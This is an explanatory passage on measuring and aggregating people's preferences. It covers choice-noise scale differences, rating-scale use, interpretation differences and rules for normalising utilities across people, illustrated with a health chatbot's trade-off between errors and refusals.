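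3. If it is below the threshold, fit the shared model again without the multiplier. If the fit is now much worse, the groups differ in noise.

Passing the test is weak evidence that two groups want the same things. Davis and colleagues show this with 318 people's choices between packages of conservation measures meant to offset damage to marine wildlife. They put 68 people who seemed to have chosen at random in one group and the other 250 in another. The separate models had log-likelihoods of −1,305.8 and −428.7, which total −1,734.5, and the shared model had −1,738.7. Twice the difference is about 8.4, below the threshold of 9.5, so the test did not reject equal weights. But the multiplier for the random group was about 0.00000002, which shrank every weight almost to zero, and any set of weights will fit random choices when shrunk that far.

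A second example has no such obvious warning sign. Davis and colleagues simulated 5,000 people who cared about four features and another 5,000 who cared about only two of them and chose more erratically. The multiplier was a plausible 0.32, and the test statistic was 0.02, far below the 7.8 threshold for rejecting the shared model. Anyone relying on that model would have concluded that the second group also valued the two features it ignored. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting every group's coefficients after rescaling, and show that misreadings are most likely when the multiplier is imprecise.

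Another of their examples is good evidence that coefficients can change in size when preferences don't. In Chile, 52 members of fishing organisations picked the most and the least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. The coefficients from the "least important" answers were about 0.37 times those from the "most important" answers, and after allowing for this difference in size, the test did not reject equal weights. The same people judged the same reasons, so the most likely explanation is that they answered the "least important" questions less consistently.

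*Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments* (Wright, Vass and colleagues, 2018) found 278 health studies that compared the preferences of different groups. Only 18 of them used a formal method to allow for differences in noise between groups. Of the studies that tested for such differences, 65 per cent found them. Researchers may be more likely to test when they suspect a difference, so the rate across all the studies could be lower.

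#### An application to health and wellbeing

In *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment*, Wang, Rowen and colleagues (2025) used the test to check whether the order of information affected people's choices. They asked 2,463 adults in the UK and Australia to choose between lives of different lengths, each described by 13 aspects of health and wellbeing. About half saw the health aspects first, and the rest saw the wellbeing aspects first.

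The test found no significant difference in noise between the two orders. In a separate test of individual coefficients, 4 of 78 differed at the 5 per cent level, about what chance alone would produce. The noise result is a little surprising for the UK, where the coefficient on an extra year of life was 0.616 with one order and 1.099 with the other. But the two models explained the choices about equally well, which fits with similar levels of noise.

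The comparison between the UK and Australia shows why researchers divide coefficients by one another. With health aspects first, the coefficient on an extra year of life was 0.616 in the UK and 0.451 in Australia. The model also fit the Australian choices less well, so the Australians may have chosen less consistently, and the coefficients alone don't show that British people value a year of life 37 per cent more. When the researchers divided each country's coefficients by its own coefficient for a year of life, the resulting values for 244 health states had a correlation of 0.96 between the countries. The worst possible state was valued at −0.634 in the UK and −0.588 in Australia.

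Ana and Ben could choose equally consistently and still have different weights, so equal noise does not by itself justify treating two groups as one. *Diverse preferences, different solutions*, a study of remote monitoring for Parkinson's disease, pooled Italian and Finnish answers after finding no significant difference in noise.

### Different uses of a rating scale

Ratings have a similar problem. Developers often rank chatbots by the average rating people give their outputs. But *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) points out that people may use the same scale differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100.

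A difference in level like this is harmless if everyone rates every chatbot, because a generous rater raises all the averages equally, but it causes errors when different people rate different chatbots. A difference in range causes errors even when everyone rates every chatbot. Suppose Ana gives chatbot P 90 and chatbot Q 40, while Ben, who avoids extreme scores, gives P 50 and Q 60. The averages are 70 for P and 50 for Q. If Ben had spread his scores more widely and given P 20 and Q 90, Q would have won by 65 to 55.

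Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use a condition from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier under which averaging is valid. Everyone must agree on which outcome is best and which is worst, and each of those two outcomes must have the same utility for everyone. They suggest translation might come close to meeting this condition, because a developer can show raters a correct and an incorrect translation to mark the ends of the scale. Stories and open-ended conversation have too many different kinds of good answer for this to work.

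One proposal is to ask each person for the probability that they would prefer one system's output to another's. In a test with stories by different sizes of GPT-3, this method recovered all five expected results, such as a preference for larger models over smaller ones, while averaging scores on a five-point scale recovered two. A probability of 0.7 is easier to average across people than a score of 70, because its meaning doesn't depend on how generous someone is. But the probability doesn't reflect how much is at stake. Someone who slightly prefers system P every time reports a higher probability of preferring it than someone who usually finds P slightly worse but occasionally finds that it prevents a disaster.

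#### Calibration questions and vignettes

A developer can try to measure how each person uses a rating scale with calibration questions, in which everyone rates something that has the same objective answer, such as how dark a grey circle is. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave such questions to about 3,350 online workers. They found that scale use differed substantially between people and was related to demographic traits. Correcting for how each person generally uses the scale changed some conclusions about wellbeing but not others.

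An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person or situation that all respondents rate along with their own situation. Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in a 2004 paper on survey research. In their best-known example, people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. When the researchers used ratings of imaginary citizens to correct for differences in how people used the scale, the order reversed.

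The correction assumes that people see the vignette in the same way and that they apply the same standards to it as to themselves. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), using English survey data about mobility and mental functioning, and found evidence against each. So even when vignettes reveal a large difference in scale use, the corrected numbers may still be biased.

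Vignettes are also harder to use for preference weights because people's ratings of the same vignette may differ when their values do. Suppose the vignette describes an assistant that refuses to say whether a common painkiller is safe to take with food. Ana rates the refusal 30 out of 100 for badness and Ben rates it 60. Ben may use higher numbers in general, or he may mind refusals more, which is what the developer wants to learn. If he does mind them more, adjusting the scores until the two ratings match would erase a real difference in values. Calibrating with a factual question, such as how long or how technical an answer is, avoids this problem, but the developer must then assume that people who use high numbers for length also use high numbers for harm.

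### Same word, different meaning

Two people can also use a scale in the same way but rate different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. These annotators may disagree about an answer even if they have the same values. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every group, and a question about helpfulness would not meet that condition here.

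Consistency checks miss this problem, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking people how they understand the criteria, or analysing differential item functioning. For this analysis, the researcher matches people from two groups who give similar answers overall and looks for questions they still answer differently. If nurses and software engineers agree on most questions about safety but not on those containing the phrase "serious error", the two groups probably understand the phrase differently.

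A real difference in values might be a reason to give people different versions of a chatbot, whereas a difference in how people interpret the question is a reason to rewrite it. For a health assistant, the developer could replace "serious error" with "advice that would send a typical patient to hospital". Researchers do not always check whether people interpret a question the same way. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* combines data from international medical trials and assumes that people in every country interpret the health questionnaire the same way, but describes this assumption as open to debate.

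People may also understand a description in the same way but value it differently, which can distort conclusions about fairness. *Is There a General Preference for the Worse Off* reports interviews with 606 Norwegians about which of two patient groups to treat: one that started in worse health, or one that started in better health but would gain more. Each participant first valued the health states, so the researchers knew how large that person thought the gains were. Measured this way, the preference for helping the worse off was weaker than earlier research had suggested. If the researchers had used average values, participants who chose the worse-off group because they believed it gained more could have appeared willing to sacrifice health for fairness.

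### The choice of unit decides the result

Now suppose measurement is perfect. Ana and Ben understand every word the same way, answer without noise, and have weights of exactly 20 and 4. The developer adds up their values to choose the version that is better for the two of them together. P has the higher total if values are counted in refusals, but Q does if they are counted in errors, which means dividing Ana's values by 20 and Ben's by 4.

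| | P, counted in refusals | Q, counted in refusals | P, counted in errors | Q, counted in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total | 24 | 20 | 2 | 3 |

Both calculations use the same answers, and neither contains a mistake. Counting in refusals assumes that a refusal is equally bad for both people, which makes an error five times as bad for Ana as for Ben. Counting in errors assumes that an error is equally bad for both, which makes a refusal five times as bad for Ben as for Ana. Boutilier's condition also implies that an error is equally bad for both if a serious error is the worst outcome on the scale and a perfect answer is the best.

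A third possible unit is money, which treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The developer could also let each person choose their own scale, but Aziz (2019) points out in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that a sum then favours whoever scales their numbers up the most. Ben could multiply all his values by 10 without changing any of his own choices, and Q would win by 110 to 60. A rule of helping whoever is worst off reverses the incentive, because it gives priority to the person with the smallest numbers.

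Let k be how much Ben minds a refusal compared with how much Ana minds one. In units of Ana's avoided refusals, the totals are

P = 20 + 4k

Q = 10 + 10k

P is better when k is below 1.67 and Q is better when k is above 1.67. Counting in refusals sets k to 1, and counting in errors sets it to 5. Neither person's choices between versions, or between gambles on versions, provide any information about k.

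### Robbins on what observation can show

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins accepted that we can find out which of two things a person prefers by offering them a choice, but argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. A blood test would measure blood, not satisfaction, he reasoned, and nobody can look into another person's mind to compare it with their own.

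Robbins was objecting to a common argument for taxing the rich to help the poor. The argument was that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Economists had good grounds for saying that an extra pound means less to the same person as they get richer. But Robbins thought that extending this to two different people required an ethical assumption that economics could not supply.

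Robbins still thought policymakers could make such comparisons. In a 1938 article, he recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected counting everyone equally, claiming to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins found this repugnant but could think of no scientific way to prove the Brahmin wrong. He thought political decisions should generally treat people as having equal capacities for satisfaction, and that those who do so should present this as a moral principle, not a finding.

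In the example, a developer may have a good reason to set k to 1, but that reason will not come from the preference data.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In a 1955 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, John Harsanyi showed that a few modest premises lead to adding up utilities. Applied to a developer choosing for Ana and Ben, they are:

- Ana's and Ben's preferences each satisfy the standard conditions for choices between lotteries, so a cardinal utility function represents each of them.
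- The developer's preferences on behalf of the pair satisfy the same conditions.
- If Ana and Ben are both indifferent between two options, the developer is indifferent too.

It follows that the developer must rank options by

a × (Ana's utility) + b × (Ben's utility)

where a and b are constants. (A constant added to the total would not affect the ranking.)

The third premise means that only Ana's and Ben's expected utilities can affect how the developer values an option. Under the lottery conditions, the developer, Ana and Ben must each value an even chance of two options at the midpoint of the two options' values. An extra point for Ana must therefore add the same amount, a, to the total whether she already has many points or few, and an extra point for Ben must always add b. A further premise, that the developer prefers an option if one person prefers it and the other doesn't object,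 makes both amounts positive.

But the theorem does not determine how large a and b are. With values counted in refusals, one developer can set a = b = 1 and choose P, while another can set a = 1 and b = 5 and choose Q, because P then totals 40 and Q totals 60. Both satisfy every premise. Requiring a and b to be equal doesn't settle the choice, because multiplying Ben's utilities by 5 changes none of his preferences but makes the second developer's weights a = 1 and b = 1. Equal weights are meaningful only once the units are fixed, and the theorem doesn't fix them. If a developer already ranks all the options, we can calculate the weights that the ranking implies, but we can't use the theorem to find out which ranking the developer ought to have.

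#### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi thought that people could fill this gap by imagining themselves as each person. In his approach, the developer imagines having an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, with that person's circumstances and tastes. To choose a version, the developer must then judge whether avoiding an error as Ana would be better than avoiding four refusals as Ben.

We make such judgements all the time, for example when we give the last seat on a train to the person who seems more tired. Harsanyi's defence of them was partly scientific. He argued that if two people behave alike and are alike in every other way we can observe, we have no grounds to suppose that one of them feels everything ten times as strongly. When people do differ, psychology might explain how upbringing and biology produced their tastes, and so help us imagine having those tastes. This is a reply to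 the Brahmin, who offered no evidence of a relevant difference.

It is less useful for Ana and Ben, who do behave differently. Two conscientious developers might imagine being each of them and reach different values of k. In a 1993 article, the philosopher John Broome criticised the idea that everyone would agree if they took into account what causes people's preferences. Knowing what caused Ana to dislike errors doesn't determine how good or bad it is to be someone who dislikes them.

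#### Later critics and defenders

Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose the developer can give an improved assistant to only one of two people, Ana and Ben, who would benefit equally. Harsanyi's premises imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving the assistant to Ana. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance, and a developer who agrees with him will not always maximise a weighted sum.

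Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether the utilities added up in the theorem measure wellbeing. Like answers to the standard gamble, they partly reflect people's caution, so the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities may not be the sum of their wellbeing. Broome defended a closer connection between utility and wellbeing in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that our idea of an amount of good is not precise until we weigh goods against one another, and that weighing them under uncertainty is one way to make it precise. If Broome is right, lottery-based utilities may be good measures of each person's benefits, but a developer would still need a way to put Ana's and Ben's utilities on the same scale.

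### Sen's partial comparability

Sen proposed a middle position in a 1970 article, *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*. Robbins's critics seemed to need an exact exchange rate between people's utilities, and Robbins seemed to allow none. Sen pointed out that we often know enough to rule out extreme rates. His example was the emperor Nero, who is said to have played music while Rome burned. We can judge that the Romans were worse off in total without knowing exactly how any pleasure Nero took compares with each victim's suffering.

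Sen's method is to consider every exchange rate that seems reasonable and to call one option better only if it has the higher total at all of them. For the health assistant, this means trying different values of k:

| k, how much Ben minds a refusal compared with Ana | Total for P | Total for Q | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 15 | P |
| 1 | 24 | 20 | P |
| 1.5 | 26 | 25 | P |
| 3 | 32 | 40 | Q |
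| 5 | 40 | 60 | Q |

If the developer is confident that k is between 0.5 and 1.5, P is better and the developer doesn't need to know k more exactly. If k could be anything from 1 to 3, the method gives no answer. The wider the range, the fewer pairs of options the method can rank. When every positive k is allowed, it can rank two options only if nobody disagrees about them.

This replaces an all-or-nothing dispute with the question of how large a range the developer can defend. Facts about people's lives can help narrow that range. If Ben lives two hours from the nearest doctor and Ana lives next to a clinic, a refusal probably harms him more, and values of k below 1 become hard to defend. But inferring utilities from such facts still requires an assumption. Christian List argues in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2003) that evidence alone never settles these comparisons.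 He says we can make them without being arbitrary if we accept a fixed link between utility and something observable, or give certain situations a special moral significance. A developer might assume, for instance, that the same injury is equally bad for everyone. Stating that assumption openly makes it easier to challenge than if it were hidden in a choice of units.

### Comparisons that need no common unit

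Some comparisons between Ana and Ben do not depend on k. Ana would accept up to 20 more refusals to avoid one error, and Ben would accept up to 4. Both weights are numbers of refusals, so we can say that Ana's is five times as large as Ben's, provided that they mean the same things by "error" and "refusal". For the same reason, a developer can report that a group's weights range from 4 to 20, or that most people's are above 10.

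Preferences that everyone shares also don't depend on comparing people's weights. Ana and Ben both prefer a version that avoids 25 refusals to P, Ana by 25 to 20 and Ben by 25 to 4. Multiplying either person's numbers by any positive amount leaves this unchanged. Aziz extends the idea to options that are close to the best. Counted in refusals, Q's total of 20 is 83 per cent of P's 24. If P has the highest total available, no available version can be more than 1.2 times as good as Q for both people, and this remains true if either person's units change. The guarantee is weak because it still allows a choice that is much worse for one of them.

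| Claim | What it requires beyond accurate measurement |
|---|---|
| Ana would accept more refusals than Ben to avoid an error | Nothing |
| Ana and Ben would both prefer 25 fewer refusals to 1 fewer error | Nothing |
| An error is worse for Ana than for Ben | A comparison of their utilities |
| Ana loses more if the developer picks Q than Ben loses if the developer picks P | A comparison of their utilities |
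| P is better than Q for the two of them together | A range for k that lies entirely below 1.67, if the developer adds up utilities |

When people disagree, a developer most needs to settle the fourth claim. On their own scales, Ana loses 10 avoided refusals if the developer picks Q, and Ben loses 6 if the developer picks P. Ana's loss is larger if k is below 1.67, and Ben's is larger if k is above it. The developer can't find out whose loss is larger by asking either of them more about their own trade-offs.

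## Choosing a common scale for different people

Ana's and Ben's answers do not reveal k, which is how much Ben minds a refusal compared with Ana. A developer who wants to add up their values therefore needs a normalisation, a rule that fixes the zero point and unit of each person's utility function. Only the unit affects which version has the higher total. P has the higher total if the rule makes k less than 1.67, and Q does if the rule makes k more than 1.67.

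*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) separates three ways of defending a rule for putting different people's utilities on a common scale. A defender might claim that the quantities the rule sets equal really are equal. Or they might accept that some people feel everything more strongly, but think it unfair to let those people dominate. Or they might think that utilities cannot be compared at all, and want a convention that people can agree on. Evidence that one person has stronger feelings than another would count against the first defence but not the other two.

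### Fixed anchors

An anchor is an outcome that gets the same number for everyone. Health economists use two, 0 for being dead and 1 for full health, so a year in full health counts as one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) whoever lives it. They do this mainly for an ethical reason. A health service that counted a cheerful person's healthy year for more than a gloomy person's would be treating some lives as worth more than others. Anchors also stay the same whichever treatments the service is comparing.

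But people may differ in how much they value being alive. Suppose Ana would give up 1 of her next 10 years to be free of migraines, and Ben would give up 3. On the anchored scale, Ben's migraines are three times as bad as Ana's. Perhaps their migraines hurt equally, and Ana would give up less time because she enjoys her life more. The scale would then give her pain less weight because the rest of her life is going well. A defender can reply that the scale is based on a decision to count healthy years equally and does not measure feelings. That position is consistent, but it means a low number for someone's pain doesn't show that the pain is mild.

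If a developer uses a perfect answer and a serious error as anchors for the health assistant, the result is the same as counting in errors, so k is 5 and Q wins. The developer could instead use an outcome that affects people more evenly, such as a night in hospital. If Ana finds that as bad as 400 needless refusals and Ben finds it as bad as 200, k is 400 / 200 = 2 and Q still wins. This takes only one more question per person, but the developer must assume that a night in hospital is equally bad for both. That would be hard to defend if Ben had small children at home and Ana did not.

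### Money

If money is the common scale, a dollar counts the same whoever pays it. Ana would pay $2.00 to avoid a serious error and Ben would pay $0.40, and each would pay $0.10 to avoid a refusal. Together they value P at $2.40 and Q at $2.00, so P wins. Because both would pay the same to avoid a refusal, k is 1.

One argument for this scale is that people can compensate each other with money. Choosing P over Q gains Ana 1 dollar and costs Ben 60 cents. If Ana gave Ben 80 cents, both would be better off than with Q. However, Ben is better off only if somebody pays him, and chatbot developers do not usually arrange payments between users.

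The main objection is that 10 cents is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one, so a sum of payments gives rich people more influence. Economists often correct for this by assuming that

value of an extra dollar = constant / income^η

where η (eta) sets how quickly the value falls as income rises. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated in 2008 that η is about 1.26, using six surveys of happiness that covered more than 50 countries. The UK Treasury's guidance on appraising policies uses 1.3.

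Suppose Ben earns half as much as Ana. With η at 1.3, the developer multiplies his payments by 2^1.3 = 2.46. P is then worth 2 + 0.98 = 2.98 and Q is worth 1 + 2.46 = 3.46, so Q has the higher total. The result changes from P to Q once Ben's income falls below about two thirds of Ana's.

The correction brings back the problem it was supposed to solve, because researchers estimate η by comparing happiness ratings from rich and poor people, which assumes that both groups use the rating scale in the same way. Income is also an imperfect guide to how much a dollar matters to someone, since Ben might have savings or Ana might have large medical bills. A developer could avoid using incomes by giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend on improvements, but this assumes that everyone's whole budget is equally valuable, which also needs to be justified.

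### Equal range

Another rule gives each person's worst option a 0 and their best option a 1, then adds up everyone's scores for each option. Economists call this relative utilitarianism.

| | S | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The rule divides Ana's values by 20 and Ben's by 10, which makes k equal to 2, so Q wins.

The best-known argument for equal range starts from Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Under one of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's ranking of P and Q may depend only on how each person ranks those two. This rules out any use of preference strength, because we can only tell how strongly Ana prefers P to Q by comparing both with something else, such as S or a lottery.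 In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting strength count, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker list.

Equal range is also fair in a simple sense. Suppose Ana and Ben each face a lottery between their favourite and least favourite versions. Raising either person's chance of getting their favourite by 1 percentage point adds the same amount to the total. Aziz compares normalising utilities to giving each voter one vote, and points out that it stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their numbers by ten.

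Other lies still work. If Ana claims that refusals don't bother her at all, her value for Q drops to 0 and P wins by 1.40 to 1.00. According to researcher Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is open to lying unless it lets one person dictate the result.

#### Adding an option that nobody wants

Now suppose the developer adds version R, which makes 10 more needless refusals per 1,000 answers than S. (This is not the version R from the earlier example with two prompts.) Both people rank R last and value it at −10, so Ana's values now run from −10 to 20 and Ben's from −10 to 10.

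| | R | S | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0 | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.67 |

P wins, although neither person has changed their mind about P or Q. Adding R widened Ana's range from 20 to 30 and Ben's from 10 to 20, so k fell from 2 to 1.5. A developer who wanted P to win could get that result by including R in the survey.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this kind of result. They propose measuring each person's range only over undominated options, those that no other option or lottery could replace without making someone worse off. They prove that, up to a choice of unit, their measure of a group's losses is the only one that meets six conditions, which include treating everyone alike and valuing a lottery at the average of its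 possible results. Adding or removing dominated options never changes the measure.

For Ana and Ben, this removes both R and S, since both people prefer P to either of them. Between P and Q, Ana's values run from 10 to 20 and Ben's from 4 to 10, so each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, which produces a tie. With only two undominated options, the method is always a majority vote and ignores how strongly each person prefers one option to the other.

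New options can still change the result if somebody wants them. Suppose version T avoids 2 serious errors but adds 15 refusals. It is Ana's favourite, worth 25 to her, and Ben's least favourite, worth −7 to him. Adding T to the list breaks the tie between P and Q in favour of P, which scores 1.31, while Q and T score 1.00 each. This is easier to accept than the effect of R, because someone might seriously propose T.

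#### One scale for every decision

R could change the result because the developer rescaled everyone's values to fit the new list. MacAskill and colleagues call this narrow normalisation. They prefer broad normalisation, which sets each person's scale once, using all the decisions that might come up. They prove that narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to everyone. Suppose a developer is considering three changes to an assistant with three users. Each change spares two users one refusal each and gives the third user five more, with a different user losing out each time. If the developer normalises each decision separately, every change passes by 2 to 1, and after all three changes every user has three more refusals than before. On a fixed scale where a refusal is equally bad for all three users, the developer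 would reject each change, because it adds five refusals and removes only two.

Gustafsson finds a similar problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Methods that normalise the theories' values, including equal variance, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory.

Broad normalisation is hard to carry out because the developer would have to list the versions it might ever build and say how likely each one is. MacAskill and colleagues concede this but defend broad normalisation as a standard for which choice is right, whether or not anyone can apply it exactly. In practice, a developer can fix the list of options before collecting any answers and refuse to rescale afterwards. That prevents manipulation during the survey, but whoever writes the list still influences k.

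### Equal variance

Equal variance divides each person's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. Over S, P and Q, the standard deviation is 8.16 for Ana and 4.11 for Ben. P then totals 3.42 and Q totals 3.66. The ratio of the two standard deviations, k, is 1.99, almost the same as under equal range.

The two methods differ more when people's values are distributed differently. Suppose Fay and Gus each score ten versions. Fay gives five of them 0 and five 100, while Gus gives one 0, one 100 and the other eight scores close to 50. Their ranges are equal. But in a choice between two of the versions Gus scores near 50, he has only a few points at stake and Fay may have 100, so Fay almost always gets the version she wants. Their standard deviations are 50 and about 22, so equalizing variance instead of range would make Gus's values count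 for about 2.2 times as much relative to Fay's.

MacAskill and colleagues make this argument about moral theories, where the same mathematical problem arises. They imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident that lying is always wrong. If both theories are given the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. It would follow that Sophie should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

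#### Two arguments from equal influence

MacAskill and colleagues also try to define what it means for theories, or people, to have an equal say. Someone who values all the options equally has no influence on the result, so one measure of influence is how far a person's values are from complete indifference. Ana's values for S, P and Q form a point in three-dimensional space, (0, 20, 10). The nearest point at which all three values are equal is (10, 10, 10), at a distance of

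√(10² + 10² + 0²) = 14.1

Ben's distance is 7.1. Setting the two distances equal is the same as setting the variances equal.

This depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the differences without squaring them, the same argument supports equalising people's average distance from their median value. If we count only the largest difference, it supports equalising their ranges. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the ordinary straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this reason isn't conclusive.

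Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. If one more person joins a very large group whose preferences we know nothing about, the new person's chance of changing the result from one option to another grows with the gap between their values for the two. What they gain from the change also grows with that gap, so their expected gain depends on the square of the gap. The average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance of the person's values, so giving everyone the same expected gain means giving everyone the same variance. If we counted only the chance of changing the result, we would equalise the average gap instead.

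Both arguments assume that everyone should have equal influence, which isn't obvious for a health assistant. Someone who relies on it to manage a chronic illness probably has more at stake in every version than someone who asks it about vitamins twice a year. Scaling everyone to equal variance or equal range removes that difference. Armstrong, who searched for a principled rule with MacAskill and colleagues, writes that in a certain sense the work failed.

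#### When someone ends up worse off

Equal variance does not solve the problem with R. Adding R to the list changes the standard deviations to 11.2 and 7.3 and lowers k to 1.54, and P then beats Q by 2.34 to 2.27.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, raises a different objection. The paper concerns agents who cannot communicate but might still each do something for the other's benefit. In one example, two players can each keep to their own plan or switch to another:

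| | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two players' values already have the same variance, so they need no rescaling. The total is highest when only player 1 switches, but player 1 is then worse off than with no compromise. Treutlein concludes that a rational player 1 would refuse to take part, and recommends using a bargaining rule to choose a compromise directly. Both players' values also have a range of 4, so scaling them to equal range gives the same result.

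The objection is serious when people can leave, as chatbot users can. It is weaker against a public body that sometimes has to impose losses on some people to help others. A developer can also answer it by ruling out any version that leaves someone worse off than the present one. Ana and Ben both prefer P and Q to S, so this rule would exclude neither.

#### Payments divided by their spread

Whitfill and Slocum used a form of equal variance when they combined payments from the five labellers of CardinalPrefs. They describe money as a natural way to calibrate labellers against one another, but they also divide each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation, so a dollar no longer counts the same for everyone.

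Dividing each person's payments by their standard deviation can reverse a result. Suppose Ana states a payment of $2.00 for one dosing error and $0.10 for one refusal, while Ben states $0.40 and $0.10. The standard deviations are 0.95 for Ana and 0.15 for Ben, so k is 0.95 / 0.15 = 6.3. Q then beats P by 7.7 to 4.8, although P was ahead in dollars.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with their theorem about which changes to a reward function leave preferences unchanged. But the theorem only allows multiplying all of one person's rewards by the same number, and the division needs a separate multiplier for each of the five labellers. Because each training pair came from a single labeller, the rewards on different prompts also end up with different multipliers.

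The division makes more sense if all five labellers are trying to express the developer's preferences and differ only in the size of their figures. Even then, each labeller needs a similar mix of prompts. Suppose one labeller gets medical questions and offers 1, 2 and 3 dollars for three improvements, while another gets questions about films and offers 10, 20 and 30 cents. The division makes their payments identical, so a better film answer counts as much as a better medical one. Assigning prompts at random would prevent this.

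Whitfill and Slocum consider whether they have normalised the labellers' payments badly. They are reassured that the combined payments form a single peak with few extreme values. This is weak evidence, because dividing each labeller's payments to normalise them gives every labeller the same spread, whether or not that is appropriate.

### Weights that sum to one

A common approach is to scale each person's feature weights to sum to one and then average them across people. If the features are 1 serious error and 10 refusals, Ana's values of 20 and 10 become 0.67 and 0.33, and Ben's values of 4 and 10 become 0.29 and 0.71. The average weights are 0.48 on the error and 0.52 on the refusals, so Q wins. Here k is 30 / 14 = 2.14.

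This is equal range applied to an imaginary pair of options, one best on every feature and one worst on every feature. The rule assumes that moving from the worst to the best is worth the same to everyone. Unlike ordinary equal range, it doesn't depend on which versions the developer can build, but it does depend on the ranges in the survey. If refusals could fall by 30 instead of 10, Ana's total would be 20 + 30 = 50 and Ben's would be 4 + 30 = 34. Then k would be 1.47 and P would win, with no change in anyone's preferences.

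Sen used a similar rule to criticise equal range. He argued that setting each person's worst option to 0 and the sum of their values to 1 looks just as fair as setting the best option to 1, so symmetry alone isn't enough to choose between them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that two people with mirror-image preferences should have equal influence, which they do under equal range but not under Sen's alternative. If one person finds most options good and a few terrible, and another has exactly the opposite values, Sen's rule gives the second person more influence.

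Zilberstein and colleagues averaged respondents' weights in the heart-transplant study. The published averages add up to one, so each respondent probably had the same total to divide among the six outcomes. Averaging then assumes that moving all six outcomes together from the bottom of their ranges to the top would be worth the same to each of the 26 respondents. For years of life gained per heart, that means moving from 5 to 22.

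An appendix to the study describes a different average, in which the squares of each person's weights add up to one. This gives more influence to people who care about many things. Someone who cares only about years of life gives them a weight of 1 under either rule. Someone who cares equally about all six outcomes gives each one a weight of 0.17 under the first rule and 0.41 under the second, or 2.4 times as much. For Ana and Ben the difference is small, with a k of 2.08 instead of 2.14.

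Zilberstein and colleagues point out that optimising for the average weights maximises the respondents' total welfare, which is true once the scale is fixed. Their appendix says that averaging requires a common normalisation, but they give no reason to prefer one normalisation to another. Equal totals are defensible here because the respondents were judging how a public system should work, not reporting how much they would gain from it, and giving each opinion the same influence is easier to justify than assuming that everyone benefits equally.

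### Units of choice noise

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count the same for everyone. This unit depends on neither money nor a list of options. Later economists, including Yew-Kwang Ng in 1975, developed the idea into an argument for adding up utilities. People do not notice small differences every time, so psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one that a person detects on a fixed share of occasions, such as 75 per cent.

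Bradley–Terry scores have a unit of this kind. A gap of 1.1 means that a person picks the higher-scoring option 75 per cent of the time, whoever that person is and however much they care. Anyone who adds different people's scores therefore treats their just-noticeable differences as equal, usually without deciding to. In the choice survey, Ana's coefficients were −4.0 per error and −0.2 per refusal, and Ben's were −0.8 and −0.2. P totals 4.0 + 0.8 = 4.8 and Q totals 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0, so P wins with a k of 1.

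Fitting one reward model to everyone's choices involves much the same assumption, although the arithmetic differs. Ana would choose P over Q 88 per cent of the time and Ben 23 per cent. If each labels the same number of pairs, P wins about 56 per cent of the comparisons and the model's fitted gap is about 0.2, whereas the average of their separate gaps is 0.4. The pooled model is closest to an average of scores when the gaps are small, because choice frequencies then rise almost in proportion to the gaps.

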